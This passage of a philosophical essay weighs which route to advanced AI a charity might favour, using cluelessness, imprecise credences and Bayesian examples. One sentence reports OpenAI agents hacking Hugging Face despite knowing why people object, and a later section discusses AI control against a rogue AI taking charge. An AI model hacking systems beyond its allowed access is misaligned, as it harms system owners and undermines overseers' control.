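A catch-all for unlisted routes should not include the possibility that no route ever succeeds. The four posteriors in the Bayesian example assume that one will. If there is a 10% chance that none does, each shrinks by a tenth, and machine learning falls from 88% to 80%. Adding that 10% to the unlisted routes instead would make an undiscovered technology look much more promising than it is.

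Evidence is hard to apply to a catch-all because it is unclear what evidence to expect from an unlisted route. The example gave the catch-all a likelihood of 0.05, as a compromise between the likelihoods for machine learning and emulation. A likelihood of 0.01 would have lowered its credence from 10% to about 1%, and a likelihood of 0.20 would have raised it to 16%. Some people would rather keep that whole range than choose a single number.

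A deadline limits the credence for unlisted routes more than the evidence does. To come first by 2035, an unlisted route would have to be invented, funded and developed in nine years, and overtake an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In the Bayesian example, if machine learning does not come first, emulation has a 38% chance, unlisted routes 38% and enhancement 23%. Someone planning for a long stall in machine learning should therefore take an unlisted route as seriously as emulation, although each has only a 4% chance overall.

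People usually reserve too little credence for possibilities they haven't listed, as the experiments with incomplete lists of car faults found. Cotra reserved 10%, but only for the possibility that training would need far more computation than her anchors implied. The largest error turned out to be in another part of her model and in the opposite direction. A forecaster who sets aside 10% for unlisted routes may therefore still be overconfident about the listed ones.

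## Cluelessness about which route to favour

A forecaster could know the exact odds of each route coming first and still not know which one to support. Suppose brain emulation has only a 4% chance of coming first. A charity might fund it anyway, because the world could be much safer if emulations arrived before other advanced AI. Or it might refuse, because brain research could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. To decide, the charity needs to know what its money would change and whether that change would be good.

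Philosophers call the second difficulty cluelessness, the condition of having no justified view on which of two actions has the better overall consequences.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes when both people reach later stretches of pavement, which holds up others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows, is then a consequence of helping the old lady. These effects will probably matter far more than the help itself, and nobody can predict whether they will be good or bad.

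The effects of favouring one route are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with √n. With 10,000 such effects, the total is typically around 100 units from zero.

But the effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal credence, so they make no difference to the decision. Equal credences failed for the routes to advanced AI because the answer depended on how we divided up the list. Here each story has an exact counterpart, so there is a natural way to divide them. Greaves regards this simple kind of cluelessness as harmless.

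In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reason to think that one action's unforeseen consequences would tend to be substantially better, some reason to think the same of the other action, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the children it saves, but saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we have no justification for treating them as equally strong.

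*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even if she is right about the simple cases, the choice between routes is a complex case.

### The case for and against emulation first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of having ems before any other advanced AI. People know a lot about how human minds behave, so they might understand an em better than an AI of unfamiliar design. An em would start with human motives. The transition might also be slower, which would give everyone more time to react.

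In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought that emulation would probably be safer the sooner it came, because the first ems would run on slower computers and change the world more gradually. They suggested more tentatively that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, since there would then be more ems at the start. They also thought that much depended on computer security, because ems would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves could easily steal computing time.

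The argument from human motives has some gaps. People with great power often abuse it, and an em with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change might not keep the original person's character. The contrast between ems and other AI has also narrowed since 2014, because language models learn a great deal about human values from text. However, a model can know what people value without caring about it. For example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face even though they presumably knew why people object to hacking.

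The main worry about funding emulation is that it might first produce neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI, and such AI would not have a person's motives. Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to be less safe, on average, than AI built on other principles, partly because its builders could imitate brain mechanisms they didn't understand.

Brain research has contributed little to the most recent advances in AI, such as the transformer, which came from engineering. But the largest gap in the knowledge needed for emulation is the slow rules by which synapses change, and developers who want AI to keep learning on the job would be very interested in those rules. Discovering them could help AI companies quickly, while emulation would still need years of scanning.

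Even if ems came first, someone would probably go on to build designed AI, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose going straight to designed AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the arrival of ems carries a 10% risk. If having ems then cuts the risk from designed AI to 12%, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21%, slightly worse than without them. If it cuts that risk to 8%, the total is about 17%.

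These numbers are invented, but they show why Bostrom found the comparison so difficult. He thought ems would probably make the later transition to AI safer, but found it very unclear which order had the lower total risk. In his view, developing emulation first looked attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how well ordinary people would manage the arrival of AI.

### The case for and against enhancing people first

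Bostrom looked more favourably on first raising the intelligence of the people who would manage the arrival of superintelligence. Developers can make AI more capable largely by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superintelligent system. Control therefore depends more on foresight, so smarter researchers might speed up work on control more than progress in AI itself.

The argument depends on enhanced researchers speeding up work on control more than work on AI. Suppose that AI needs 25 more years of work and reliable ways to control it need 30. If enhanced researchers did both kinds of work 1.3 times as fast, AI would arrive after 19 years and control after 23, which is still too late. If they sped up AI by a factor of 1.2 and control by 1.5, control would be ready after 20 years and AI after 21.

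More intelligent researchers might not choose to work on control, though. AI companies would pay them to make AI more capable, and governments might race to enhance their own populations. Selecting embryos for intelligence doesn't select for caution. The children would also have to grow up first, so a new programme could help only if advanced AI came late. In that case, ordinary researchers would have longer to work on control too.

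### Choosing with a set of probabilities

One response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a best guess for every uncertain quantity and choose the action with the highest expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be right, but explores an alternative. If the evidence doesn't favour one probability over others, a person could have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probabilities instead of one number.

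Representing credence with a set of probabilities requires a new decision rule, because different probabilities in the set may favour different actions. The maximality rule excludes an action only if another available action has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, a working paper that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2021, applied this rule to a comparison that many donors would find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. His argument has four steps:

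1. Almost all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the distant future, such as tiny changes in the risk of human extinction.
2. The evidence about those effects is too ambiguous to justify a single probability.
3. A reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
4. Under the maximality rule, a donor who wants only to do the most good may therefore choose either charity.

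Mogensen says he cannot prove the third step and relies largely on intuition. The step is easier to accept for emulation, where there are specific arguments both that funding would help and that it would backfire.

#### An invented example

Suppose that a large grant for emulation gains 10 units of value if it causes ems to come first, and costs 4 if it speeds up brain-inspired AI. Let p be the chance of the gain and q the chance of the cost. The grant's expected value is 10p − 4q, compared with 0 for making no grant. If p could be anything from 1% to 10% and q anything from 2% to 20%, the extreme combinations are:

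| Chance that ems come first (p) | Chance of speeding up brain-inspired AI (q) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | +0.92 |
| 10% | 20% | +0.20 |
| 1% | 2% | +0.02 |
| 1% | 20% | −0.70 |

The expected value ranges from −0.70 to +0.92, so its sign is undetermined. The maximality rule therefore permits the charity either to make the grant or to decline it.

This is different from thinking that the two options are equally good. If they were, any small advantage would make one better than the other. Suppose the research would also help to treat a brain disease, which adds 0.1. The range becomes −0.60 to +1.02, so the sign is still undetermined.

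The calculation assumes that any p can go with any q, which may exaggerate our ignorance. A discovery that greatly helped emulation would probably also help brain-inspired AI. If q were always twice p, the two ranges would stay the same, but the expected value would be 10p − 8p, or 2p, which is always positive. We therefore need to specify which combinations of p and q are reasonable, as well as a range for each.

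#### Problems with the rule

The maximality rule can let people pass up a guaranteed gain. Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone's credence in a claim spans a range, say 20% to 80%, and they know they will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule permits turning down each bet in turn.

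Another rule ranks actions only by their worst expected value. It would reject the emulation grant, because −0.70 is worse than 0. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He claims that no alternative to maximality is clearly better overall and that we should therefore avoid conclusions that conflict with it, though he doesn't claim that maximality is correct.

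### Outcomes that nobody has considered

The charity in the example knows what could go right or wrong and is unsure only about the odds. In a 2025 essay series, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that our problem is worse because of unawareness. Many of the outcomes that would determine whether an action does good have never occurred to us, and we can describe others only in general terms.

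A general description such as "ems come first" could mean a million copies of a cautious scientist or of a dictator's bodyguard. DiGiovanni proposes breaking each description into more specific scenarios and giving each scenario a value. He then considers every reasonable way to distribute probability among them, which produces a range of expected values for each action. As under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution.

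His own example is AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm an AI can do even if it has bad goals. He considers four kinds of future. The next table uses one set of his guesses for how much control work changes the chance of each and how good each would be.

| Future | Change in chance (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in charge | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people in charge | +1.0 | 2.0 |
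| Malevolent people in charge | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by the corresponding value and adding the results gives +0.0058, so the work does good. If a future with benevolent people in charge is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks both values are defensible, because we know so little about how people or AIs would use that much power.

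Ordinary decisions mostly escape this problem. Someone who eats a sandwich can't list everything that might go wrong, but they understand roughly how food affects the body and have eaten thousands of meals safely. We have no similar understanding of the long-term effects of superintelligence, and no past experience of them.

#### Giving the catch-all a value

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill responded to the general worry about unawareness in their defence of longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. They suggested giving the catch-all for unimagined outcomes a value as well as a probability. A later discovery might change that value, but new information can change any estimate, and such a change doesn't make the earlier decision irrational.

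DiGiovanni replies that we have no good way to choose the value. We can't assume that unknown benefits and harms balance, because the outcomes we have thought of are a biased sample. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues discuss. If this makes the known arguments for emulation look too strong, the catch-all should count against it, but the bias could just as well make them look too weak. People have also been wrong about whether an action would help or harm. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI seemed clearly useful, but they may have encouraged people to found AI companies.

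In the emulation example, the catch-all adds another term to the expected value. If that term could be anything from −1 to +1, the range widens to between −1.70 and +1.92. Even in the version where q is always twice p, the expected value could now be positive or negative.

The argument is most convincing when applied to the sum of all consequences for all time. A charity that mainly wants people alive today to get through the next few decades safely faces fewer unknowns, though rapid progress in AI could make even those decades very unfamiliar. The argument also doesn't favour doing nothing, because the consequences of that are just as hard to assess. DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the permitted options for other reasons, such as a duty to address wrongs happening now.

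### The value of precise guesses

Many critics think that refusing to settle on one number throws away useful information. In *War and Chance*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman presents evidence that replacing exact probabilities with coarser ones makes forecasts about international politics considerably less accurate. The loss is largest for the best forecasters.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2021) describes a forecast he made in December 2017, when he put a 10% chance on another European Union country scheduling a referendum in the next year on leaving the union or the euro. He knew very little about politics in most of the 27 countries and did almost no research, but he was right to think a referendum unlikely. Someone whose credence ranged from 5% to 60% could not have said whether to bet against one at even odds.

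Lewis reports that on the questions he answered, the median forecaster's error score was about 0.32 and his own was about 0.23. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.5. He concludes that quick, precise guesses about complicated questions are usually better than chance.

He also objects that, under the maximality rule, a single probability can prevent a verdict. In the table for the emulation grant, three of the four combinations favour making the grant, but the rule still gives no verdict. Lewis thinks we usually have some sense of which probabilities are more plausible. Giving the four combinations equal weight, for example, would put the grant's expected value at +0.11. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a related proposal, though a commenter doubts that a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond what is true of every probability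 in it. DiGiovanni replies that the weights would be as arbitrary as a single probability.

Another disadvantage of very wide sets is that evidence may never narrow them. Suppose someone's credence in a coin landing heads covers every probability between 0 and 1. It will still do so after a thousand flips, because for each of those probabilities, some member of the original set yields it after updating on the flips.

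The forecasting evidence supports precise credences about which route will come first much more than about which route to favour. Forecasters find out within a year whether a country has scheduled a referendum, and they can learn from their mistakes. Nobody has ever been able to check a guess about whether developing technologies in one order rather than another made the long-term future better. Lewis replies that the two kinds of question differ only in degree, since political forecasters also have to combine many uncertain arguments. But political forecasters can see which ways of combining arguments have worked.

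### Cluelessness as a reason to investigate

Lewis agrees that complex cluelessness is a real problem, but describes it without imprecise credences. A credence is resilient if further thought would hardly change it, and fragile if further thought might change it a lot. Our credence that a moment's delay will lead to a better child being born is resilient, so there is no point in investigating. Our credence that economic growth is good for the long-term future is fragile, because even a week of study might change it.

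On this view, the right response to complex cluelessness is to investigate the fragile credences that matter most. Someone who has to decide immediately should still use their best guess.

Either of two findings would settle whether the emulation grant has a positive or negative expected value. If researchers showed that q is below 2.5%, the expected value would be positive for every p in the range. If they showed that p is below 0.8%, it would be negative for every q. The Metaculus forecasters who gave emulation at most a 1% chance of coming first suggest that p is near the bottom of its range or below it, though they weren't assuming a large new programme. Historians of science could help estimate q by studying how often brain research has led to advances in AI.

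DiGiovanni objects that research may answer the easier questions while the harder ones still leave the sign undetermined. For example, if we learned that q was exactly 10%, the grant's expected value would still range from −0.30 to +0.60. Research can also have harmful side effects, such as drawing AI companies' attention to the most useful findings about the brain. These are good reasons to choose research questions carefully, but some questions could still settle the decision, as the threshold for p shows.

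### Actions that help under every route

A charity that can't decide which route to favour could look for work that would be useful whichever one comes first. Better computer security is a plausible candidate, because it would make ems harder to steal and other organisations' systems harder for AI agents to break into. Another is preventing irreversible outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, so that people who know more can make the important decisions later. Greaves and MacAskill consider actions of this kind among the most robust to uncertainty.

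An action can help under every route and still do harm overall, because it may change which route comes first. Suppose that the future is worth 50 if machine learning comes first and 90 if emulation does, and that better security adds 1 in either case. If better security also lets AI companies move faster, and so lowers the chance that emulation comes first from 4% to 1%, that change in the odds reduces expected value by 0.03 × 40, or 1.2, for a net loss of 0.2.

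DiGiovanni objects more generally that an action is robustly good only if its aim is good in light of all its consequences and the action advances that aim. Either condition can fail. More secure computers might help a company hide evidence that its AI is dangerous, and a grant for security research might produce tools that attackers can use. Nobody can check whether the work would help under routes that aren't on the list.

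Security work still looks better than funding emulation, because its benefits don't depend on an unlikely route coming first. That judgement relies on a best guess about the side effects of security work. Lewis would accept such a guess as a reason to act, but DiGiovanni would not.
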